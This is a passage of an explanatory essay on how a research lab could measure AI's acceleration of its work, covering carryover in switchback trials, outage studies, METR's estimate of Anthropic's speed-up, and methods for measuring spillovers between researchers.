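### What carries over from one month to the next

In the invented lab, colleagues' AI accounts for 2 of the 15 experiments a researcher finishes in a month with AI. Suppose half of that comes from lasting code, such as Ines's repaired data loader, and half from help that stops at once, such as answers from colleagues who have asked an agent. A researcher then finishes 11 experiments in a month without AI instead of 10. Because the lasting code adds one experiment to both kinds of month, the difference between them doesn't include it. The measured gap is therefore 4 experiments instead of 5, and the measured speed-up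 is 15/11, or 1.36, instead of 1.5.

Unfinished work also carries over from one month to the next. An agent may start an experiment on the last evening of May that finishes in June, and the lab would credit the result to a month without AI. Leaving lasting code aside, suppose a tenth of all experiments finish in the month after they began, and that months with and without AI alternate. Each month with AI records $0.9 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 10 = 14.5$ experiments, and each month without it records $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 15 = 10.5$. The gap shrinks from 5 to 4. If a coin flip decided each month's condition, the gap would shrink only to 4.5, because half of all months would follow a month in the same condition. The lab can avoid this error by crediting each experiment to the month in which it began, although people might then launch many agent jobs just before AI is switched off.

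People who know that AI is coming back may save up work for it. Suppose each researcher postpones one experiment from a month without AI to the next month with it, and does nothing useful in the time this frees. Each then finishes 9 experiments instead of 10 in the first month, and 16 instead of 15 in the second. The gap between the months grows from 5 to 7, though the total stays at 25. Announcing each coin flip only on the morning it takes effect would make postponing riskier, since AI might stay off for another month. But a researcher facing a week of tedious porting might take that risk.

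Using AI can change researchers' skills, which can bias the result in either direction. What Paul learned from an agent's explanations in May helps him in June, which makes the gap too small. If he let the agent do everything and forgot how the training code works, he will be slower in June than if he had never used AI, which makes the gap too large.

### Longer periods and discarded weeks

Statisticians have two main remedies for carryover, and both depend on it fading reasonably soon. Bojinov and colleagues assume that it lasts at most a known number of periods, $m$. If $m$ is two weeks, a week's output depends only on whether AI was on in that week and the two before it, so the analysis can compare weeks that ended three straight weeks with AI to weeks that ended three straight weeks without it. In a twelve-week trial, the design with the best worst-case performance uses a coin flip at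 the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9 to decide whether AI is on, which gives blocks of four, two, two and four weeks. If the lab doesn't know $m$, it can run several switchbacks designed for carryovers of different lengths and see whether the estimates agree.

Carryover may also fade gradually instead of stopping after a fixed time. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that the effect of an action at time $t$ on a later time $t'$ shrinks at least as fast as

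$$e^{-(t'-t)/t_{\text{mix}}}$$

where $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the system takes to forget. The remedy is a burn-in, which means throwing out the data from a set time after each switch. The gain is large in a long trial. Without a burn-in, halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods, whereas with one it takes only a little more than four times as many.

A burn-in would work well for some of the carryover in a lab. If the effect of leftover agent jobs fades with a $t_{\text{mix}}$ of one week, only $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of it remains after three weeks. The benefit of code lasts much longer. If it fades with a $t_{\text{mix}}$ of 100 weeks, 97% remains after three weeks, and the lab would have to wait 300 weeks, almost six years, for it to fall to 5%.

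Longer blocks help for a similar reason, since most weeks in a six-month block are far from the last switch. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* describes how the measured effect approaches the total effect as treatment continues, but warns that errors can be larger if the effect rises and falls along the way. This could easily happen in a lab. Output might fall sharply in the first week without AI while people look up commands they have not typed for a year, recover as they rearrange their work, and then fall again as maintenance piles up.

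Long blocks also allow few random assignments. A year holds six two-month blocks, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of them for AI. If AI made no difference, all three blocks with AI would still beat all three without it one time in 20 by chance. Discarding the first month after each switch would also lose up to half of the year's data. Bojinov and colleagues call this lack of precision a central difficulty of switchbacks, because precision depends on the number of random assignments rather than the number of people in the lab.

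Neither remedy removes the stock of code, tools and knowledge that AI has built up over years. In the invented lab, the lasting code adds 1 experiment in the first week without AI and still adds almost 1 after three months. The lab could leave AI off until people had rewritten the code by hand, but by then its chips, staff and research questions would have changed too. Each month with AI also adds to the stock, which raises output in all later months, whether AI is on or off. The switchback does not count this increase as an effect of AI. The design is therefore best at measuring what the lab gains from AI within a month or two, starting from the code and infrastructure it already has.

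### What happened when AI stopped unexpectedly

No lab seems to have published a switchback of this kind, but AI tools have sometimes failed or become unavailable outside any experiment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how economists use abrupt events as substitutes for random assignment. Such studies often look at programming because public code repositories record in detail who did what and when.

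The clearest evidence of carryover in people comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers, and workers with access resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. When the software broke down and stopped offering suggestions, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they first got it, apparently because they had learned from it. The improvement was larger after longer use.

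An estimate based on an outage at that company would therefore have understated the assistant's benefit to workers, because they kept some of that benefit when the software failed. The lasting benefit might be smaller in a lab. Support workers read every suggested reply before sending it and can remember the good ones, whereas a researcher who delegates a whole task to an agent may never read most of the code. The finding also comes from an early tool based on GPT-3, and from work in which each chat ends within an hour.

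On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country until April 28. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. At the same time, Italians searched for and used more tools for bypassing internet blocks, including Tor, which hides a user's location.

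The two-day drop in Italian developers' output is better explained by people losing time while they looked for a way around the ban, as Kreitmeir and Raschky favour, than by ChatGPT having doubled their output. Discarding the disrupted days, as a burn-in does, would not have fixed the comparison, because many people were probably using ChatGPT again by the time output recovered. A lab's staff would have the same temptation. If their output returned to normal in the third week of a month without AI, the lab could not tell from output alone whether they had adapted or cheated.

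Later work makes the drop look less certain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, analysed the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users around the ban. Less experienced users in Italy produced more and better work in the short term, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Both papers concern a chatbot from early 2023 that could not run code on a developer's machine or work for hours by itself, so neither effect is a guide to what researchers would lose if today's agents were switched off.

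More recent interruptions have removed one model but left others available. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, most of the developers Hua followed went back to an older Claude model, and their work hardly changed. There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of a complete outage of coding agents. Such a study would have to check what else failed at the same time. For example, OpenAI's shutdown of its container service in July interrupted training as well as agents, so a fall in output that month would not show what researchers lose when only AI is unavailable.

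### Comparing the whole lab with its own past

A lab can also measure its acceleration without taking AI away from anyone, by comparing its progress now with its progress a few years ago. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at METR. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing use, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores of unreleased models.

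The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared how steeply they rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful dates for this purpose was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because it puts models never released to the public on the same timeline as the rest. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at its old pace.

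Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

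METR's overall estimate of a twofold acceleration also draws on evidence it could not publish, and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period. Most of the team supported the estimate but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting point, since Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

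An estimate like this includes every spillover inside the lab. If Ines's agent repairs the data loader, everyone's models improve sooner, and if agents' experiments clog the queue, everyone's models improve later. The trend reflects both effects, as well as the effect of code and tools that AI has built up since the earlier period, which a switchback would miss.

Researchers were already using coding assistants in 2024 and 2025, however, so the earlier period doesn't show how fast the lab would be without AI. If those tools made Anthropic 10% faster than it would have been with none, and AI caused all of the later doubling, AI would now be making the lab 2.2 times as fast. Even a perfectly measured trend would show only a doubling, because its baseline already includes some AI use.

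### Separating AI from compute, hiring and new methods

It is harder to say how much of the doubling comes from AI, and Anthropic's own safety policy depends on the answer. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy counts acceleration as dramatic if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

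In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, working from the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. Both figures are too uncertain to show whether the speedup was above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

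The simplest reading of METR's 80% figure for AI's share is that if progress rose from 1 to 2 units a year, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, the lab would make 1.2 units of progress a year, so AI makes the lab $2/1.2$, or about 1.67, times as fast. METR says the 80% figure is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews did not settle how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

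METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, was not the cause. That leaves the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. The argument uses a model in which $L$ is research labour, including AI's, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments:

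$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles $L$ and the lab doubles $C$ to match, progress doubles. With the old number of chips, AI would have multiplied progress by only $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. In proportional terms, AI's labour accounts for 55% of the increase and the extra chips for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% reduces AI's share of the whole acceleration to 44%. On the same simple reading as before, AI would make the lab $2/1.56$, or 1.28, times as fast, instead of 1.67 times.

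Whether to count the extra chips as an effect of AI depends on the question. If the lab bought them only because AI gave it more ideas to test, a government asking how much sooner the next model will arrive because of AI should count both the extra ideas and the chips, since the lab would have had neither without AI. A manager deciding whether to switch AI off next month already has the chips, and a switchback answers this question because the lab has the same chips in months with and without AI. Tadepalli's calculation also assumes that the lab expanded its computing in full proportion to AI's help, which may not be true if chips were scarce or expensive.

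A new training method could produce the same trend without any help from AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup in late 2025, so the company may have got the same boost a year later. This is a serious alternative because one cause explains both companies' records. It less clearly explains why progress has stayed fast through 2026, which METR mostly attributes to AI.

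Random assignment would help to separate these explanations. If the lab flips a coin each month, new methods, staff and chips are as likely to arrive in a month with AI as in one without it. If the doubling were due entirely to reinforcement learning, output would stay roughly the same when the lab switched AI off, since the researchers would still know the method, but if it were due to AI's everyday help, output would fall within weeks. METR used a random draw in its pilot with two Claude models, so hiring and chips can't plausibly explain the 1.8-fold speed-up it found. But that result concerns one script, whereas the Anthropic trend covers a whole lab.

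The two approaches also measure different kinds of output. A new model takes many months to develop, so a lab can't compare the capabilities index between June and July. It would have to count something quicker, such as finished experiments, and then work out what that means for progress. In Cotra's calculation, doubling the rate of overall progress takes far more than double the labour. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast allowing for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding those improvements, and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

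In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate would be lower if experiment compute had grown as Tadepalli suggests. Researchers in a switchback could therefore finish five times as many experiments with AI even if their lab's models improve only twice as fast.

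Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted them. METR's table of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, which makes its judgement more credible but does not replace the evidence. Anthropic also gave METR what METR calls "AI speedup analyses", but METR does not specify in its summary of the data whether any involved withholding AI at random.

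## Can an experiment measure the spillovers instead of preventing them?

A lab can give AI to a larger share of researchers in some groups than in others, then compare the researchers without AI across groups. If they finish more experiments when most of their colleagues have AI than when few do, the difference is a spillover, and the lab can add it to the direct effect to estimate the total effect. The method works well only if the groups have little influence on one another, and it needs more groups than most labs have.

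### Drawing the treated share first

Two-stage randomisation uses two lotteries. The first sets the share of each group that will get AI, and the second picks which members get it. Crépon and colleagues used this design to measure displacement among French job seekers.

Suppose a lab has three divisions with separate code, chips and staff, and the first lottery assigns them treated shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. As in the earlier invented lab, a researcher finishes 10 experiments a month, plus 3 if they have AI access, plus 2 times the treated share, which is now the share in their own division.

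| Treated share of the division | Withheld researchers' output | Treated researchers' output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| 75% | 11.5 | 14.5 | 3 |

The gap within each division is the direct effect, and it is 3 everywhere. The new information is in the second column. Withheld researchers finish one more experiment at 75% than at 25%, so the spillover slope is

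$$\frac{11.5 - 10.5}{0.75 - 0.25} = 2$$

In the lab with harmful spillovers ($g = -2$), withheld researchers would finish 9.5, 9 and 8.5 experiments, a slope of −2. In an ordinary trial the gap was 3 in both labs, so it could not show which lab had the harmful spillovers.

To get the total effect, the lab extends both columns in a straight line. Withheld output falls to 10 at a treated share of 0%, treated output rises to 15 at 100%, and the difference is 5, which is correct. But no division was at 0% or 100%, so the lab has to assume that both trends stay straight where it has no data.

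That assumption can fail even when the three observed points lie exactly on a line. In the earlier example, shared code adds 1 experiment once a quarter of researchers have AI and never adds more, while queues subtract 2 times the treated share. Withheld researchers finish 10.5, 10 and 9.5 experiments in the three divisions, and treated researchers finish 3 more in each. Extending the lines gives 11 with no AI and 12 with AI for everyone, a total effect of 1. But researchers actually finish 10 without any AI, so the true total effect is 2. The extrapolation is wrong because the line bends somewhere below 25%, where the benefit of shared code first appears.

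The lab could avoid the assumption by including some divisions at 0% and others at 100%. A division at 0% is the hardest to run, because everyone in it must give up AI, and it is useful as a baseline only if the other divisions' use of AI doesn't affect it.

### When divisions affect one another

Now suppose that only half of the spillover comes from a researcher's own division and half from the rest of the lab. The three divisions are the same size, so the average treated share in the rest of the lab is 62.5% for the division at 25% and 37.5% for the division at 75%. Withheld researchers finish $10 + 0.25 + 0.625 = 10.875$ experiments in the division at 25% and $10 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 11.125$ in the division at 75%.

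The slope is now 0.5 instead of 2, and the estimated total effect is 3.5 instead of 5. Using many small divisions would help a little, because the rest of the lab would then have about the same treated share whichever division a researcher was in. The slope would be close to 1 and the estimate close to 4. The lab would get about the same estimate by randomising whole teams, if teams contained the same half of the spillover.

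If all the spillovers came from lab-wide infrastructure, researchers without AI would finish 11 experiments in every division. The slope would be zero, and the lab might conclude that there were no spillovers, even though spillovers accounted for 2 of the 5 experiments that AI adds.

### The cost in precision

In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) calculated how much two-stage randomisation reduces precision. They assume that groups don't affect one another and that average outcomes depend on how many colleagues are treated, not on which ones. One of their examples has 100 groups of 10 people with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, and they measure errors in standard deviations of the outcome.

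An experiment that only compares fully treated groups with untreated ones has a standard error of 0.087. Leaving half the people in the treated groups untreated, to measure spillovers on them, raises it to 0.097. Using two different treated shares as well as untreated groups, to measure how effects change with the share treated, raises it to 0.104. The last design would need about 43% more people to be as precise as the first.

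The slope is harder to estimate. Even the best design for it in this example, which treats 13% of people in half of the groups and 87% in the other half, has a standard error of 0.191. Shares that far apart make a difference easier to detect, but the design has no untreated group to serve as a baseline, and it can't test whether the relationship is a straight line, because that takes at least three shares. The five equally spaced shares that Crépon and colleagues used would give a standard error of 0.240 here.

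A lab is much smaller. Suppose it has 240 researchers in 12 divisions of 20, with four divisions at each of the three shares. Output has a standard deviation of 3 experiments, and the intraclass correlation is 0.2. Under the formula that Baird and colleagues derived, the trial would estimate the slope as 2, give or take 4.6. It would estimate the direct effect as 3, give or take about 0.8. The second margin is smaller because this estimate compares people in the same division. So the lab would learn quite precisely how AI affects its user's output, but not whether colleagues' AI raises or lowers it.

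Varying the treated share is worth this loss of precision only if spillovers exist. Cai and Pouget-Abadie (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, showed that without spillovers, it is best to randomise either individuals or whole clusters. Better designs can reduce the loss. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) redesigned a cash transfer trial that had treated a third of the villages in some groups and two thirds in others. The new design increased the effective sample size for spillovers by 100% to 250%, while limiting the increase in the direct effect's worst-case variance to 25%. With the largest of these gains, the lab's margin of error on the slope would shrink from 4.6 to about 2.5, which is still larger than the slope.

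Standard margins of error can also mislead when there are few groups. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) presents tests that remain valid however few groups there are. Suppose a lab has four divisions of 20 researchers and gives AI to 25% of the researchers in two divisions and 75% in the other two. The 75% divisions have only five researchers each without AI, so the lab also picks five at random from those without AI in each 25% division. It then compares the average output of these researchers between the two pairs of divisions. If colleagues' AI made no difference to any researcher without it, these people would have produced the same amount whichever share their division had been assigned. The lab can therefore work out what the comparison would have been under each of the six ways of assigning the shares to the four divisions.

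Even if the real assignment gives the largest difference of the six, that would happen by chance one time in six. Comparing three divisions with three others allows 20 assignments, so the lab can only just reach the usual 5% threshold. With one division at each share, as in the first example, no useful test is possible.

### Running two kinds of trial side by side

A lab that only wants to know whether spillovers exist can run an individually randomised trial and a cluster-randomised trial at the same time, as Airbnb did with guest fees. Without spillovers, the two estimates should agree. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2017) had already made this comparison at LinkedIn, in *Detecting Network Effects*.

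The researchers tested two changes to the algorithm that ranks posts in a user's feed. If a change leads one person to comment more, that person's contacts see more comments, including contacts who still have the old algorithm. The researchers divided the network into clusters of connected users and randomly chose some clusters in which everyone would get the same version of the algorithm. They assigned the other users individually. They then measured how many times each user visited the site and engaged with the feed.

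The first experiment covered 20% of LinkedIn's users for two weeks and found no significant difference between the two estimates. The second covered 36% for four weeks. Its cluster estimate was about three and a half times the individual one, as expected if spillovers were helpful, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.256$). The difference became significant ($p = 0.048$) only after the researchers subtracted each user's activity before the trial, which lowered the ratio to about two and a half. They tested each experiment in two ways, so one result just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

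Saveski and colleagues think the first experiment found nothing because the new algorithm had little effect. The clusters also kept few contacts together. With 10,000 clusters, as in the second experiment, only 21% of connections were between people in the same cluster, so spillovers along the other 79% could easily cross between conditions in both halves of the experiment.

If a test on a fifth of LinkedIn's users can miss spillovers, a lab should expect to miss them too. In the example of the lab with 240 researchers in 30 teams of 8, randomising individuals gives a gap of 3 and randomising teams gives a gap of 4. To detect this difference, the lab could randomise individuals in half of the teams and assign the other half as whole teams. With the same standard deviation and intraclass correlation as before, the difference of 1 would have a standard error of about 1, so the test would detect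 it about one time in six.

This lab would therefore learn very little from finding no difference. The true difference could still be as large as 2 experiments in either direction. Help and queues might also cancel out within teams, or spillovers might reach the whole lab equally. In the last case, both trials would give a gap of 3 however many people took part. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a system that runs the two kinds of trial side by side by default, which makes sense for a company that runs many large experiments. A lab that can run only one trial would do better to put everyone in the design it trusts more.

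### Measuring each person's exposure

Two-stage randomisation treats everyone in a division as equally exposed to colleagues' AI. In practice, Paul may work with Ines every day while the person beside him works alone. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) shows how to use such differences. The method requires an exposure mapping, a rule that determines each person's exposure from the result of the lottery and their connections.

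A simple mapping has four categories, depending on whether a researcher has AI and whether at least one close colleague does. A finer one could use the link strengths $w_{ij}$ that a lab might calculate from its work records:

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, z_j}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

If half of Paul's total link strength is with Ines and she is his only colleague with AI, his exposure is 0.5.

The lottery gives researchers different chances of each exposure, depending on how many close colleagues they have. Suppose half of a lab's 160 researchers have one close colleague and finish 8 experiments a month when nobody around them has AI, while the other half have three close colleagues and finish 12. The lab average without AI is 10. If a coin flip decides whether each person gets AI, a researcher with one close colleague has a 1 in 4 chance that neither of them gets it. A researcher with three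 has a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four gets it. The lab can therefore expect 25 unexposed researchers, 20 with one close colleague and 5 with three. Their plain average is 8.8 experiments, which is too low because it includes too few well-connected people.

The remedy is to weight each person by the inverse of their chance of having the exposure they got. If $\pi_i(d)$ is researcher $i$'s chance of exposure $d$, and $D_i$ is the exposure they actually have, the estimated average output under exposure $d$ is

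$$\hat{\mu}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,D_i = d} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i(d)}$$

Here each of the 20 counts four times and each of the 5 counts sixteen times. The result is $(20 \times 8 \times 4 + 5 \times 12 \times 16)/160 = 10$, as it should be. In a real network the chances are harder to calculate by hand, but the lab can estimate them by simulating its lottery thousands of times and counting how often each person ends up with each exposure.

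The weights matter in realistic networks. Aronow and Samii simulated trials on real friendship networks from American schools. In these simulations, having a treated friend raised the number of after-school activities a student did by about 0.5. A plain comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42 activities, while the weighted estimate was right on average.

They also applied the method to a real programme against conflict among pupils. A lottery chose 28 of 56 schools to host it, and a second chose half of the eligible pupils in those schools to take part. At the start of the year, pupils had named the schoolmates they spent time with. The outcome was whether a pupil reported wearing a wristband that showed support for the programme. Compared with pupils in the other schools, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to report wearing one, and non-participants with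 a participating friend were about 15 points more likely. For non-participants without such a friend, the increase was about 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The method can't estimate the effect of an exposure that someone has no chance of having. If Ines and Paul use the same data loader as everyone else, and treated engineers' agents keep changing it, no random assignment leaves Paul unexposed. A very high treated share causes nearly the same problem. If 95% of a lab has AI and Paul has ten close colleagues, the chance that at least five of them lack it is about 1 in 16,000. Almost everyone then has an exposure between 0.8 and 1, which leaves almost nobody with lower exposure to compare them with.

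### Which records could measure exposure?

Labs already keep many of the records needed for an exposure mapping, but each record shows only part of how one researcher's AI use affects another researcher's output.

| Record | What it could measure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship of code | How much of the code Paul runs came from colleagues' agents | Code pasted from a chat window has no label, and a label doesn't show which lines a person wrote |
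| Code reviews | Whose comments shape Paul's code | The reviewer's name doesn't show whether an agent found the problem |
| Help requests | Who answers Paul's questions, and how quickly | Conversations at a desk leave no record |
| Agent logs | Which files colleagues' agents changed and which runs they rescued | They miss tools outside the lab's systems and don't show who benefited |
| Job queue | How long other people's experiments delayed Paul's | The delay may be the same for everyone |

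Measuring exposure from records of the trial itself can also mislead. If Paul has a productive month, he runs more code, asks more questions and comes into contact with more of his colleagues' AI work. His exposure would then be high because his output was high, and the analysis would wrongly attribute that output to AI. The lab should therefore measure connections before the lottery, as the researchers did with school friendships, so that only the lottery determines which of those connections are to people with AI. The lab can still use the trial records to check whether people with high predicted exposure received more AI-written code, and to spot new connections, such as Paul turning to Ines once he can no longer ask an agent.

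### When the mapping is wrong

A wrong mapping can still give a meaningful estimate, though for a narrower question. Suppose Paul and his colleagues each have two close colleagues, and each close colleague with AI adds 1 experiment to a person's output. The lab's mapping records only whether at least one of the two has AI. If half the lab is treated, two thirds of exposed people have one close colleague with AI and one third have two, so the estimated effect of exposure is 1.33 experiments. If 95% of the lab is treated, about 90% of exposed people have two, and the estimate is 1.9. Each estimate is a correct average for the trial it came from but can't be applied to the other trial.

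Sävje makes a related distinction in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021). A lab can use exposures to define the effect it wants to estimate without assuming that they capture everything that matters about colleagues' AI. But it needs that assumption to predict what would happen at a different treated share, and estimating the total effect requires such a prediction.

The lab has no general way to check its mapping against the trial's results. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, any such test is no better than guessing without the data.

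A simpler version of the problem shows why. In one hypothetical lab, AI has no effect, and a random half of the researchers finish 5 experiments a month while the rest finish 15. In a second lab, AI moves everyone who would have finished 5 up to 15 and everyone who would have finished 15 down to 5. A trial in either lab would produce the same random mix of 5s and 15s, because each person works in only one condition. Spillovers can go undetected in the same way.

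Tests can still detect some kinds of error in a mapping. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) compares several candidate mappings at once while limiting the risk of rejecting a correct one. A mapping that passes may still be wrong. Gao and colleagues also give a test that reliably detects spillovers in large trials if each person's output changes linearly with the share of their contacts who are treated. The test's error bound grows with the fifth power of the largest number of contacts anyone has, divided by the number of people in the trial. If that largest number is ten in a trial of 240 researchers, the ratio is over 400, so the guarantee would be no use to a lab.

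Other recent methods don't need an exposure mapping, but they do need some knowledge of who affects whom. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (He and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) allows for spillovers between groups in a two-stage trial. One of its examples is a South African trial that offered people in some communities a small payment to test themselves for HIV. People were more likely to take the test if their relatives were offered the payment too, and families often spanned several communities.

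Their method needs a list of the people who might affect each participant, but not how or how much. Listing too many people is safer than listing too few, but the method's guarantees require the lists to stay short compared with the size of the trial. In a lab where everyone shares one scheduler and one data loader, a complete list for each researcher includes everyone.

Another approach allows spillovers to reach everyone but assumes they get weaker with distance. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains that this assumption can make it possible to estimate the effect of treating everyone, although the estimate may be biased in a trial of limited size. The assumption is reasonable for advice, which Paul gets mostly from people he knows, but not for a data loader, which affects him just as much if an engineer he has never met repaired it.

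### Reporting a range

If a lab can't defend a single figure for the total effect, it can report the range consistent with its data and stated assumptions. In the example with three divisions, it might replace the straight line with the weaker assumption that the spillover slope is between 0 and 4 when 0% to 25% or 75% to 100% of researchers have AI. Output would then be between 9.5 and 10.5 experiments without any AI, and between 14.5 and 15.5 with AI for everyone. The total effect would therefore be between 4 and 6 experiments. With 12 divisions of 20 people, chance errors would widen this range to roughly 2 to 8.

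*Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) develops bounds for when the mapping itself is wrong, given a limit on how wrong it can be. These rely on the exposures the lab recorded, so unlabelled AI code and missing connections can distort the bounds too.

If spillovers reach the whole lab, the lab needs a sensitivity analysis, in which it recalculates the answer under different guesses about what it couldn't measure. Suppose a trial of whole teams finds a gap of 4 experiments per researcher between teams with and without AI. If spillovers simply add up, the total effect is 4 plus whatever AI in the rest of the lab adds to an average researcher's output. If the lab thinks this addition is between −1 and 2, it should estimate a total effect between 3 and 6. If it is sure only that the addition isn't negative, it can still conclude that the total effect is at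 least 4.

The lab can also work out how large the unmeasured spillover would have to be to change its conclusion. For AI to add nothing overall, other teams' use of it would have to reduce each researcher's output by 4 experiments a month. The lab should be able to tell from the job queue and review records whether delays could plausibly cause a loss that large, even if it can't measure the delays exactly.
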